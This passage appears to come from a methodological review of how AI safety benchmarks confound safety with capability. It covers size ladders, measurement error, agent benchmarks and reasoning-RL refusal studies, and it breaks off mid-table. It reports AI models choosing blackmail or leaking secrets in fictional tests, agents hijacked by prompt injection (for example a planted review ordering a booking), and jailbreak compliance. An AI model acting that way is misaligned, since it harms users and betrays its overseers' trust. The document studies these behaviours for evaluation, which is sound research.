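Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show how large the bias can be in real data. They gave 1,234 people a short biography of Colorado Supreme Court judge Allison Eid. A randomly chosen group also learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible U.S. Supreme Court nominee, which lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. When the researchers controlled for how far people thought her politics were from their own, which they had asked about after the biography, the estimate shrank to −0.057 and was no longer statistically significant.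 Among people who felt close to her, the estimate was +0.257.

None of the adjusted figures can be trusted as a direct effect. Learning of the endorsement made people think Eid was more conservative, so those who still felt close to her were more conservative than those who felt close to her without knowing about it. Controlling for closeness therefore undid the comparability that random assignment had created. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in leading political science journals had conditioned on something the treatment could have changed. They warn that the resulting bias can be any size and in either direction.

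Psychologists face a similar problem when they study metacognition, people's ability to judge their own performance. They often hold task performance constant, and *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* argues that this may introduce bias as easily as remove it.

Comparing models of different sizes from one developer carries less risk of confounding than comparing a mixed collection of models. If every model in the size ladder was trained on the same data mix, the mix can't bias the slope of the baseline line. But other things may still vary with size, such as how long each model trained or how much safety tuning it received.

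Readers can calculate how wrong the slope would have to be to change the conclusion. For property C, the adjusted change would be zero at a slope of 3/10.2, or 0.29. Hidden causes would therefore have to account for nearly two-thirds of the fitted slope of 0.8. Readers who know how the developer built the models can judge whether that is plausible.

### Noise in the capability score

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) uses the textbook example of ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, which correlate because both increase on hot days. In the paper's simulation of 120 days, the correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, as it should. Controlling for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, which an unwary analyst would take as evidence that ice cream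 contributes to drowning.

The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that real differences in temperature produced 40% of their variance and error produced the rest. A control measured with error removes only part of the confounding. A larger sample doesn't remove the rest, and it makes the analyst more certain of the wrong answer. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with weak correlations of 0.2, a respectable reliability of 0.8 and 30,000 observations, the false-positive rate is 25% instead of the nominal 5%.

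On a size ladder, error in the capability scores flattens the baseline line. Random error adds to the variance of the scores but not to their covariance with safety, so

fitted slope = true slope × reliability

For property A, capability explains the whole improvement. The true slope is 0.8 and the mean capability gain is 10.2 points, so the correct prediction is 8.16 points. If the reliability is 0.7, the fitted slope is on average only 0.56, so the prediction falls to 5.7 points. This leaves a spurious gain of about 2.4 points, which the developer might credit to the training. For a property that worsens with capability, the same error would create a spurious loss.

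The baseline models on this ladder range from 30 to 70, so the error in the capability score would need a standard deviation of about 10 points to lower its reliability to 0.7. That can happen if the score depends on small mathematics tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one lucky answer adds about 3 points. The error is much smaller with large anchor benchmarks, but it still matters when the baseline models are close together in capability. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, an error with a standard deviation of 2 points lowers the reliability to 0.69.

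Researchers can estimate the capability score's reliability by running the anchors repeatedly or comparing two halves of them, and then divide the fitted slope by that estimate. Neither method detects lasting errors such as contamination. When the reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values. For property A, which has a fitted slope of 0.56, the adjusted change is +2.4 if the reliability is 1, the value implied by leaving the slope uncorrected. It falls to +1.0 at a reliability of 0.8, zero at 0.7 and −1.4 at 0.6.

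### Differences between models and changes within one

The baseline line describes how safety varies with capability across different models. The adjusted change applies that line to a single model as it changes during training, where the slope may differ.

Suppose reasoning RL adds 10 points of capability, and each of these points raises safety by 0.2 points. Safety rises by 2 points, entirely through capability, so the direct effect is zero. But if the slope between baseline models is 0.8, the predicted rise is 8 points and the adjusted change is −6. The model is indeed 6 points less safe than an ordinary model of equal capability, but not because a separate harm offset the benefit of capability.

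Senn (2019), in *Red herrings and the art of cause fishing*, raises this objection to a version of Lord's paradox in which two dining halls serve different diets. Adjusting for students' starting weights gives the right effect of diet only if starting and final weight are related in the same way between halls as within a hall, which nobody can check with only two halls.

There is some evidence against assuming equal slopes for language models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* correlated capability with safety separately for each of six developers that had at least four models. The sign of the correlation varied between developers, though this analysis still compares finished models.

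Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, instead followed two small models through reinforcement learning, measuring capability and monitorability (how well someone reading a model's written reasoning can detect what influenced its answer). In the 1.5B model, monitorability rose with capability on mathematics but tended to fall in most other subjects. In the 4B model, monitorability was negatively related to capability on mathematics and positively related on code. A baseline line with a single slope could not have predicted monitorability from capability in both models.

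### Size, capability and five rungs

Larger models on a ladder are also more capable, so the baseline slope combines the effect of capability with any other effect of size. Reasoning RL changes capability but not size, so the prediction should use only the capability part of the slope. If capability accounted for 0.3 of property C's slope of 0.8 and size for the rest, the predicted gain would be 3.1 points instead of 8.2, and the entire shortfall would disappear.

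The obvious remedy is to add size to the baseline regression, but five rungs can't support it. Suppose that the models have 1, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The correlation r between capability and the logarithm of size is then 0.997. Including both multiplies the standard error of the capability slope by

1/√(1 − r²)

which here is about 12. With the 2-point scatter assumed in the worked example, the standard error rises from 0.06 to 0.76, nearly as large as the slope itself. The predicted safety change then has a standard error of almost 8 points.

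At a given size, only the trained models differ in capability. Using them to separate the effects of size and capability would require knowing how much of their change in safety is direct, which the analysis is meant to find out.

The pooled regression has a related weakness. It fits four coefficients to ten points, five for each of its two lines, so one unusual model can change either line's slope considerably. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) correlated the harmful behaviour that emerged under reinforcement learning with model size and capability. In one of three test environments, the correlation with size depended heavily on a single 13B Llama model, and the correlation with capability on a single 0.5B Qwen model. Leaving out one model could reduce these correlations to 0.12 and 0.10, respectively. Strong correlations also arise easily by chance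 in small panels. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found one among seven models, but it disappeared with 18.

Researchers should recompute the adjusted change leaving out one model at a time. If removing a single model changes the sign, the result mostly reflects that model.

### Rungs that are not independent

The interval for the mean adjusted change assumes that the rungs are independent. But models in one family share pretraining data, reinforcement-learning problems and reward code, so a flaw in any of these can shift the adjusted change at every rung in the same direction. All the adjusted changes also use the same fitted slope, so an error in that slope shifts them together.

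Senn (2018), in *On the level. Why block structure matters*, uses simulated data on 200 students in 20 halls, where each hall serves one of two diets. Because diet varies only between halls, there are 20 units, not 200. An analysis by hall gives the effect of diet a standard error of 0.78 kg. Treating the students as independent gives almost the same estimate of the effect but a standard error of 0.36 kg, which overstates the weight of the evidence by a factor of 4.7.

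Suppose the direct effect of reasoning RL varies with a standard deviation of 4 points between model families and 1 point between model sizes within a family. Estimates from five sizes in one family will agree closely, and the usual formula gives their mean a standard error of 0.45 points. But as an estimate of the effect across families, that mean has a standard error of about 4 points. Using one model from each of five families would reduce it to 1.8 points.

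Variation between developers can be large. After adjusting for capability, *Safety, or Just Capability?* estimated that the developer accounted for about 34% of the variation in models' ranks on one safety test and 57% on another. A single ladder gives no estimate of this variation, so an interval calculated from it applies only to that family and training recipe.

Pearl objected in the comments on Senn's post that nobody can settle a causal question in the language of variances. Senn replied that a causal analysis without standard errors gives no way to weigh one study against another. Both points apply to the ladder. A causal diagram shows what the adjusted change would have to mean, but not how much evidence five related models can provide about it.

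### Better designs

The easiest improvement is to test checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during reinforcement learning. Researchers can then measure how safety changes with capability within one model instead of estimating that relationship from other models. Suppose capability rises by 8 points in the first 100 steps while safety stays flat, and safety then falls by 5 points while capability rises by only 2 more. Capability is then unlikely to explain the fall.

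Xiong and colleagues found that timing mattered. When they trained on mathematics alone, monitorability rose by as much as 0.11 on a 0-to-1 scale within 300 steps, then fell by 0.04 over the next 500. But the 0.11 gain is the best of several checkpoints, so chance probably inflates it.

Two measures that both rise during training will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. To avoid this, *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, removes the time trend from both measures before correlating them. It computes one correlation per run and averages over runs, because 50 checkpoints from one run are not 50 independent observations.

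For stronger evidence, the developer can train a second copy of the model as a comparison arm, with the same prompts, settings and number of steps, but with rewards assigned at random instead of for correct answers. Any consistent difference in safety between the two arms must then come from rewarding correctness. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses a similar control in research on harmful fine-tuning. Each model has a twin with the same configuration and random seed, and only the answers in the training data differ. The study measures capability separately and flags any model whose capability falls more than 5 points below its starting level.

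Capability can change even when the reward is random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Contamination may explain the gain, since the model could reconstruct 54.6% of the test when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Yet in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised one version of OLMo 2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% accuracy, even though its training prompts contained only random tokens and an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

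The comparison arm therefore isolates the effect of the correctness reward, which is narrower than the effect of reasoning RL as a whole. Developers need to measure capability in both arms. A third arm could raise capability by the same amount through a different method, such as further pretraining, to show how that gain affects safety without reasoning RL. Montgomery and colleagues caution that such experiments need a treatment that changes the mediator and affects the outcome only through it, which is difficult to arrange.

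A comparison with another kind of reasoning training is less informative. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained by reinforcement learning with two 32B models that learned reasoning from worked examples. The training data differed as well as the method, so either could explain a gap between the groups.

Developers should also repeat the training with different random seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained one configuration three times. The models reasoned in Greek every time, as intended, but the share of replies that lacked the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. A researcher with only one run of each version could easily mistake that variation for an effect of the recipe. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on code with three seeds and found that accuracy varied more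 at 7B (a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points) than at 32B (0.5 or less). If safety scores behave similarly, the smaller models need the most repeated runs.

Repeated runs within one model family don't show whether a result holds for others, and much of the early research on reasoning RL used Qwen models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that both random and incorrect rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics score but eventually lowered Llama 3.1 8B's. A developer who can do only a few more runs would learn more about reasoning RL in general by training two or three sizes from each of several families than by adding more sizes from the same one.

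## Do agent-safety scores say anything that capability scores do not?

Agents use tools to act on someone's behalf, for instance by sending email or moving money. A model needs the same skill to finish a long harmful task as a long useful one, so safety and capability are even harder to separate in agents than in chatbots. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 audit, covered four agent-safety benchmarks and up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025. It examined whether the four scores rank models alike, how closely they follow capability, and whether they predict other behaviour once capability is held fixed.

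The audit's capability score was the average of each model's standardised results on 500 MMLU questions and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Both are exams, so the audit's adjusted figures control for a model's knowledge and its reasoning on exam questions, but not for its skill with tools or its ability to plan.

### What the four benchmarks test

In *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024), the model reads a record of what an agent has already done and decides whether the agent behaved safely. The model takes no actions itself. In one record, a user leaving home asks the agent to turn off the electrical devices, and the agent turns off the security cameras as well. The correct label is "unsafe". The benchmark tests whether a model recognises a risk, much as ETHICS tests whether it knows what people consider wrong.

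In the other three benchmarks, the model controls the agent. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a user might ask for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews tells the agent to book an appointment. The benchmark combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wants.

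*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers the same danger in longer tasks. It contains 97 everyday tasks, such as paying a bill or reserving a hotel, with attacks planted in the data. After each task, a program checks the simulated bank account or inbox to see whether the user, the attacker or both got what they wanted.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 tasks in which the user asks for something openly malicious, such as finding a forger on the dark web and ordering a fake passport by email. The model is given harmless imitations of real tools. It earns partial credit towards its harm score for each requirement of the task that it meets, and the safety score is 1 minus the harm score.

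Only five models in the audit completed AgentDojo, too few to support any conclusion. The other three benchmarks had 18 models in common.

### The scoring rule can decide the answer

R-Judge ranks models by F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

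Suppose a model answers "unsafe" every time, without reading anything. Its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, π. Its score is then

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this uninformative strategy scores 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that five of 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five had some ability to distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

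In the benchmark's first results, Yuan and colleagues compared their 11 models with random guessing, which scores 51%. Only GPT-4o, at 74%, scores higher than the constant answer. On the records of injection attacks, a 7B Llama 2 model caught 92% of the unsafe cases but recognised only 7% of the safe ones, and its F1 was 63%. A 7B Mistral model caught only 16% of the unsafe cases but recognised 91% of the safe ones, and its F1 was 25%. Yet the average of the two percentages, called balanced accuracy, is close to 50% for both models, which is what random guessing would achieve.

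The metric also determines whether R-Judge appears to be a capability test. The table shows rank correlations across 20 models in the audit. Specificity is the share of safe records that a model labels as safe.

| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Recall | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 |

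R-Judge scores can appear to follow capability closely or to be nearly independent of it, depending on which metric is calculated from the same answers. Balanced accuracy is the better guide because a model has to classify both safe and unsafe records correctly to score well. Specificity has the opposite defect to F1, since a model that calls every record safe scores a perfect 1. Its low correlation with capability is therefore not evidence that it measures safety better. On balanced accuracy, R-Judge behaves like the other tests of moral and factual knowledge that Ren and colleagues found near the top of their table in 2024.

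### When failure counts as safety

A model can get a good AgentHarm score by refusing a malicious task or by attempting it and failing. Suppose a weak model refuses 20% of the tasks and meets 30% of the requirements in the rest. Its harm score is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so its safety score is 0.76. A stronger model refuses half of the tasks but meets 90% of the requirements in the others, which gives a harm score of 0.45 and a safety score of 0.55. The stronger model gets the lower safety score even though it refuses far more often.

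Something like this probably happened in the audit. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, at 0.89, but had the second-lowest GPQA score. On InjecAgent, it produced usable output in only 116 of 300 cases, which suggests that it struggles to operate tools at all.

Andriushchenko and colleagues designed the score this way to detect attacks that stop a model from refusing but leave it too incoherent to do damage. They note that among non-refusing models of one family, the more capable ones score as more harmful. They also provide a harmless version of every task and record refusals separately, so a researcher who reports all three numbers can tell whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it. The audit used only the combined score in its main analysis.

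Prompt-injection tests have the same problem. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest this is because a weak model may try to follow the injected instruction but fail to carry it out. InjecAgent partly addresses this by excluding unusable outputs from the score, which matters most for a model like Llama 3.1 8B. It resisted 32% of attacks among its usable outputs, but the two recalculations mentioned earlier give 12% if unusable outputs count as failures and 74% if they count as safe.

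Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) call this effect "security by incompetence" in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They reviewed 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found that 24 report only safety, not whether the agent can do useful work. They recommend comparing models that succeed equally often on harmless tasks, and publishing each benchmark's correlation with capability.

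In a comparison across model sizes, a score like AgentHarm's is likely to make reasoning RL look harmful. If the training makes a model better at completing multi-step tasks, its safety score will fall even if it refuses the same requests as before. The baseline trend line can correct for some of this, but only as far as the capability score reflects skill with tools. Comparing success on the harmless versions of the tasks before and after training would show more directly whether the model had become more capable.

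### What remains after adjusting for capability

To test whether the safety scores carry information that capability scores do not, the researchers compared them with three measures from outside the four benchmarks. The first was success on 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated user. The second was how often a model avoided blackmail and leaking secrets across 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. The third was safety on 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published jailbreak prompts.

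The first row of the table gives plain rank correlations with capability, and the other rows give partial rank correlations. The number of models varies from 19 to 21.

| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, specificity | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
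| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

More capable models did better at the retail tasks, and none of the safety scores added detectable information about task success. A safety score that did would presumably reflect some capability that the exams had missed, but the study is too small to rule this out. With 18 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.62 for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The intervals run from −0.79 to +0.23 for AgentHarm and from −0.28 to +0.62 for InjecAgent, so sizeable correlations in either direction remain possible.

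The correlation of −0.44 means that the more capable models chose blackmail or leaking more often, but its interval includes zero (−0.85 to +0.09). Rates ranged from 1% of decisions for o3-mini to 85% for Mistral Large. When the panel was enlarged to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, and among the 19 new models alone it was +0.07. The interval for the change between panels also includes zero. The data therefore show neither that capability makes models more prone to blackmail nor that the link no longer holds for newer models.

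The original panel gave stronger evidence for a more modest claim, that capability scores do not predict whether models avoid blackmail in the same way that they predict success on the retail tasks. Among the 20 models with both results, capability's correlation with avoiding blackmail was 1.00 lower than its correlation with task success (interval 0.49 to 1.48). The retail tasks were not repeated on the larger panel, so nobody knows whether the difference holds there.

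R-Judge's results again depend heavily on the metric. Across the 18 models common to the three benchmarks, its adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail was +0.41 using specificity and −0.46 using recall. Neither correlation is statistically significant, and reporting only one would be misleading.

The clearest positive result is the correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm scores and jailbreak resistance. Resampling whole developers gave a 95% interval of +0.17 to +0.97. Shared capability can hardly explain this correlation, since capability had almost no correlation with jailbreak resistance. Incompetence with tools doesn't seem to explain it either, because the jailbreak test involves no tools, and replacing the AgentHarm score with a plain refusal rate lowers the correlation only to +0.67. A general tendency to refuse also seems unlikely to explain it, because among 17 models AgentHarm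 scores had no relation to refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The researchers interpret the result as agreement between two tests of the same behaviour. Both measure whether a model goes along with a harmful request, so their agreement is good evidence that this willingness is a stable trait that exam scores do not capture. It is not evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general, and AgentHarm scores had an adjusted correlation of only +0.13 with avoiding blackmail.

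Two models never produced a valid AgentHarm result. Across every possible pair of scores for them, the correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78. But in the least favourable case the interval widened to include zero, so strictly speaking, the finding applies only to models that can operate the tools.

### Conflicting rankings and small panels

The safest model on one benchmark may be one of the least safe on another. These five models come from the 18 in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, with safety scores on a 0-to-1 scale and GPQA in percent.

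| Model | R-Judge, specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 30.4 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 40.2 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 44.0 |

Across 18 models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of +0.02. Early in the project, with only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off in which the models that were best at recognising harmless behaviour were also the most likely to do harm.

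They then drew many random sets of seven models from the 18. A quarter of these sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about as often as two unrelated measures would by chance. With five models, the size of a typical ladder, unrelated measures reach that level nearly half the time. Even 18 models is a small sample, and the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which single developer was left out.

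Li and colleagues had already compared 12 newer models on four benchmarks: AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to hit a performance target. They measured agreement between the four resulting rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 when they are unrelated. W was 0.10, so there was no sign of agreement.

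The low W somewhat overstates how much the benchmarks disagree. Ten of the 12 models resisted every InjecAgent attack, so that benchmark hardly ranked them. On AgentHarm, nine of the 11 models with results had harm scores between 0.04 and 0.16, with widely overlapping intervals, so their order is mostly noise. Ties and noise lower W even when two benchmarks measure the same thing.

The large reversals are more convincing. Grok 4.20 had the worst scores on AgentHarm (0.74) and ODCV-Bench (0.67), but it was the hardest model to hijack on AgentDojo, where 40% of attacks on it succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ODCV-Bench (0.12), but every AgentDojo attack on it succeeded.

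That 100% figure needs some caution. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Only 0.5% of the attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the previous version, succeeded. The attacks and scenarios were different, but a jump to 100% in one version is hard to believe, even though Li and colleagues consider the vulnerability genuine.

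Benchmarks can disagree without any of them being invalid, because recognising danger, ignoring an intruder's instructions and refusing to help a criminal are different behaviours, and a model may well do one without the others. The problem is that they are all labelled "safety". Yu and colleagues found that only 38% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed base their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish minor harms from serious ones, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Isolated single exchanges are what 68% of the benchmarks test, so the four agent benchmarks, despite their flaws, are closer to real use than most.

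Yu and colleagues also point out that a refusal rate doesn't measure how often people make the request. To estimate exposure, they multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones, but the estimated exposure per query is about six times as high for hateful content, partly because people ask for it nearly three times as often.

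### Differences between developers at similar capability

Models with nearly the same capability score can differ widely in agent safety, which would not happen if safety scores measured only capability. In the enlarged panel of *Safety, or Just Capability?*, three such models scored 0.99 (o3-mini), 0.70 (Grok 4.3) and 0.19 (DeepSeek-V3) for avoiding blackmail and leaks.

The developer effects mentioned earlier come from the seven developers in this panel with at least three models each. The effect size was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks. Leaving out one developer at a time gave ranges of 0.27 to 0.39 and 0.41 to 0.69, respectively, so neither effect depends on a single developer.

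Other studies support this. In the hijacking competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation (−0.31) between GPQA scores and the rate of successful attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe appear to matter more than its capability.

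Exam scores may be the wrong control, since models with equal GPQA results may differ in their skill as agents. *ActBench* (2026) partly addresses this problem by measuring usefulness on agent tasks directly. Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.938 and 0.922 on its harmless tasks, but their average safety scores on the malicious versions were 0.716 and 0.045. A gap that large between two similarly useful agents is hard to attribute to capability.

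These differences make it plausible that training choices matter, since developers decide which examples their models learn from and which behaviour they reward. But developers also differ in their pretraining data, model sizes and release dates, and any of these could contribute to the gap. The groups are also small. Across Mistral's four models, for example, capability and avoiding blackmail had a correlation of −1.00, but four models would fall into perfectly reversed order by chance one time in 24. Across Anthropic's five models, the correlation was +0.71.

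The audit can't isolate the effect of reasoning RL either, because it includes some reasoning models, such as o3-mini, but no versions of them from before that training. Reasoning models were also more likely to drop out. The researchers excluded DeepSeek-R1 from the capability-adjusted analysis because its long GPQA answers were unstable, and they lost Kimi K2.6 and two Nemotron 3 models because these gave too few usable exam answers or reasoned without stopping.

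## What does reasoning training do to the refusal of harmful requests at a fixed size?

Reasoning RL never rewards a refusal, so it might make a model more willing to help with a crime. Whether the model also stops declining unanswerable questions is a matter of honesty. The best evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after the training.

### Six models before and after

Cho and colleagues made this comparison for six pairs of Qwen2.5 models, five trained on mathematics and one on code. They gave each model 1,418 harmful requests from five collections and used an automatic classifier from the HarmBench benchmark to judge whether each response gave real help. On average, the unsafe rate fell by 3.2 percentage points after reasoning RL (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1). Two models trained instead to imitate worked reasoning had unsafe rates that were, on average, 24.8 points higher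 than that of the model they started from. Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards leaves a model's safeguards intact.

The results differ between starting models, which the average does not show. The table gives each pair's unsafe rate over all 1,418 requests, calculated from the published results for the five collections.

| Starting model | Training | Unsafe rate | Change, in points |
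|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ algorithm | 59.8% → 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO algorithm | 59.8% → 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code | 14.5% → 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | 14.5% → 16.9% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Mathematics | 26.0% → 28.6% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics | 9.8% → 13.8% | +4.0 |

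The two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B account for the entire fall in the unsafe rate. That model specialises in mathematics and already helped with about 60% of the harmful requests, so it had few safeguards to lose. In the other four pairs, the unsafe rate rose by 2.4 points on average. The paper's significance test could not detect this difference because it checked only for a rise in the pooled average.

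Even the largest fall in the unsafe rate may not be a gain in safety. On BeaverTails, the biggest of the five collections, the REINFORCE++ run lowered the rate from 62.6% to 38.0%. But the average harmfulness score from a second automatic judge, on a scale of 0 to 4, fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. The first judge, the HarmBench classifier, counts only clear and substantial help, so the trained model may have become less thorough rather than more cautious.

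The comparison with imitation is fairest at 32B, where all the trained models had the same starting point. Reasoning RL raised the unsafe rate by 4.0 points, compared with 15.2 and 34.3 points for the two models that imitated worked solutions. But RL also improved the model's mathematics much less, raising its MATH-500 score from 81.6 to 82.2, while the imitating models reached 93.2 and 91.6. A training run that hardly changes a model's capabilities may well have little effect on its refusals too.

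### A theorem about safety drift

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little change. They treat a model's response to a prompt as a random draw from a finite set of response patterns. Each pattern has a fixed chance g of earning the reward and a fixed chance s of being safe. Training maximises the average reward minus a constant β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the response probabilities have moved from the starting model's.

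The best solution gives more probability to patterns that are likely to earn the reward:

new probability of a pattern = old probability × w / E[w], where w = e^(g/β)

E means the average under the starting model. Average safety after training is therefore E[s × w] / E[w]. Subtracting the average safety before training, E[s], leaves

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

The paper presents the size of the right-hand side as an upper bound on the change, but its proof shows that the two are equal. The covariance is negative when the patterns that earn rewards tend to be unsafe.

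Suppose a model attempts a request half the time and otherwise declines. Every attempt is unsafe and earns the reward, while declining is always safe but never earns it. If β is 1, the weights are 2.72 for attempting and 1 for declining, with an average of 1.86. The covariance between weight and safety is −0.43, so safety changes by −0.43/1.86 = −0.23, from 50% to 27%.

If g and s are statistically independent, their covariance is zero and training leaves safety unchanged. Cho and colleagues argue that a well-designed reward achieves this, for example by being zero outside the target task. Every pattern would then receive zero reward on a harmful request, so all the weights would be equal and the probabilities would not change.

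The argument is weakest in its step from the training problems to harmful requests. The training objective is an average over mathematics problems, so it does not constrain responses to prompts outside training. But a neural network uses the same weights for both, so a tendency to attempt every problem could carry over to harmful requests. The theorem does not account for this transfer because it describes an ideal solution found separately for each prompt.

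For prompts where independence fails, the paper offers a worst-case limit:

|change in safety| ≤ √χ², where χ² = E[ρ²] − 1

Here ρ is a pattern's new probability divided by its old one. The limit is useful only if the probabilities change little. In the experiments, β was 0.0001 at 7B and 0.001 at 32B, which makes the ideal solution put almost all its probability on the most rewarded patterns. If those patterns originally had half the probability, ρ is 2 for them and 0 for the rest, so E[ρ²] is 2 and the limit is 1, which permits a change of 100 percentage points. The case that reasoning RL preserves refusals therefore rests on the experiments.

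### Two sizes and a capability control

Two of the six pairs come from the same mathematics training applied to Qwen2.5-Instruct at 7B and 32B. On BeaverTails, the unsafe rate rose from 14.3% to 17.1% at 7B and from 9.9% to 15.7% at 32B, so the larger model started safer but its unsafe rate rose more. Based on the published standard errors, the rise at 32B is nearly four times its standard error and hard to attribute to chance, but the rise at 7B is only 1.7 times its standard error. On the other four collections, some rates rose and others fell.

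Safety is 100 minus the unsafe rate, so the two starting models score 85.7 and 90.1. These scores and the models' mathematics scores define a line that serves as the baseline for the capability-adjusted change at each size, shown in the next table.

| Measure of capability | 7B (raw change −2.8) | 32B (raw change −5.8) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −1.7 | −5.9 |
| MATH-500 | −1.8 | −6.4 |
| AIME 2024 | −11.7 | −10.3 |
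| Mean of the three | −4.6 | −7.3 |

At 32B, controlling for capability makes the loss of safety look worse under every capability measure. The larger starting model is more capable and safer, so the line predicts that safety will rise with capability, but safety fell. At 7B, the effect of the control depends on the measure. The trained model lost a point on both GSM8K and MATH-500 but gained 6.7 on AIME, so the line predicts a small fall in safety using either of the first two measures and a large rise using AIME.

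None of these figures estimates the effect of reasoning RL. The line passes through only two starting models, so the error in its slope can't be measured. On AIME, those two models differ by a single problem. For the mean of the three tests, the average adjusted change is −5.9 points, with a 95% interval from −23.6 to +11.7. All three tests cover mathematics, the subject of the training. The training recipe also differed slightly between sizes, with a KL penalty ten times as strong at 32B. A line through more models would still assume that capability gained in training affects safety as much as an equal capability difference between models does.

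None of the refusal studies discussed here runs the full adjusted regression on a size ladder trained with one recipe, though these two sizes come closest. On the OLMo 2 ladder, the result for the average of safety tests was inconclusive. Tan and colleagues' seven sizes of Qwen2.5 already share one recipe, so the missing study may need little more than running a refusal benchmark and some general-knowledge tests on those models.

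### One base model, several rewards

The Allen Institute for AI applied reinforcement learning directly to its 7B Olmo 3 base model in five ways, which differ in training data and in what the reward measures. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports unsafe rates for the five resulting models on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench (436 prompts) and AILuminate (1,200). The first two columns of figures are based on judgments by Claude Haiku 4.5, and the last on those by the judge supplied with SORRY-Bench.

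| Training of the base model | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
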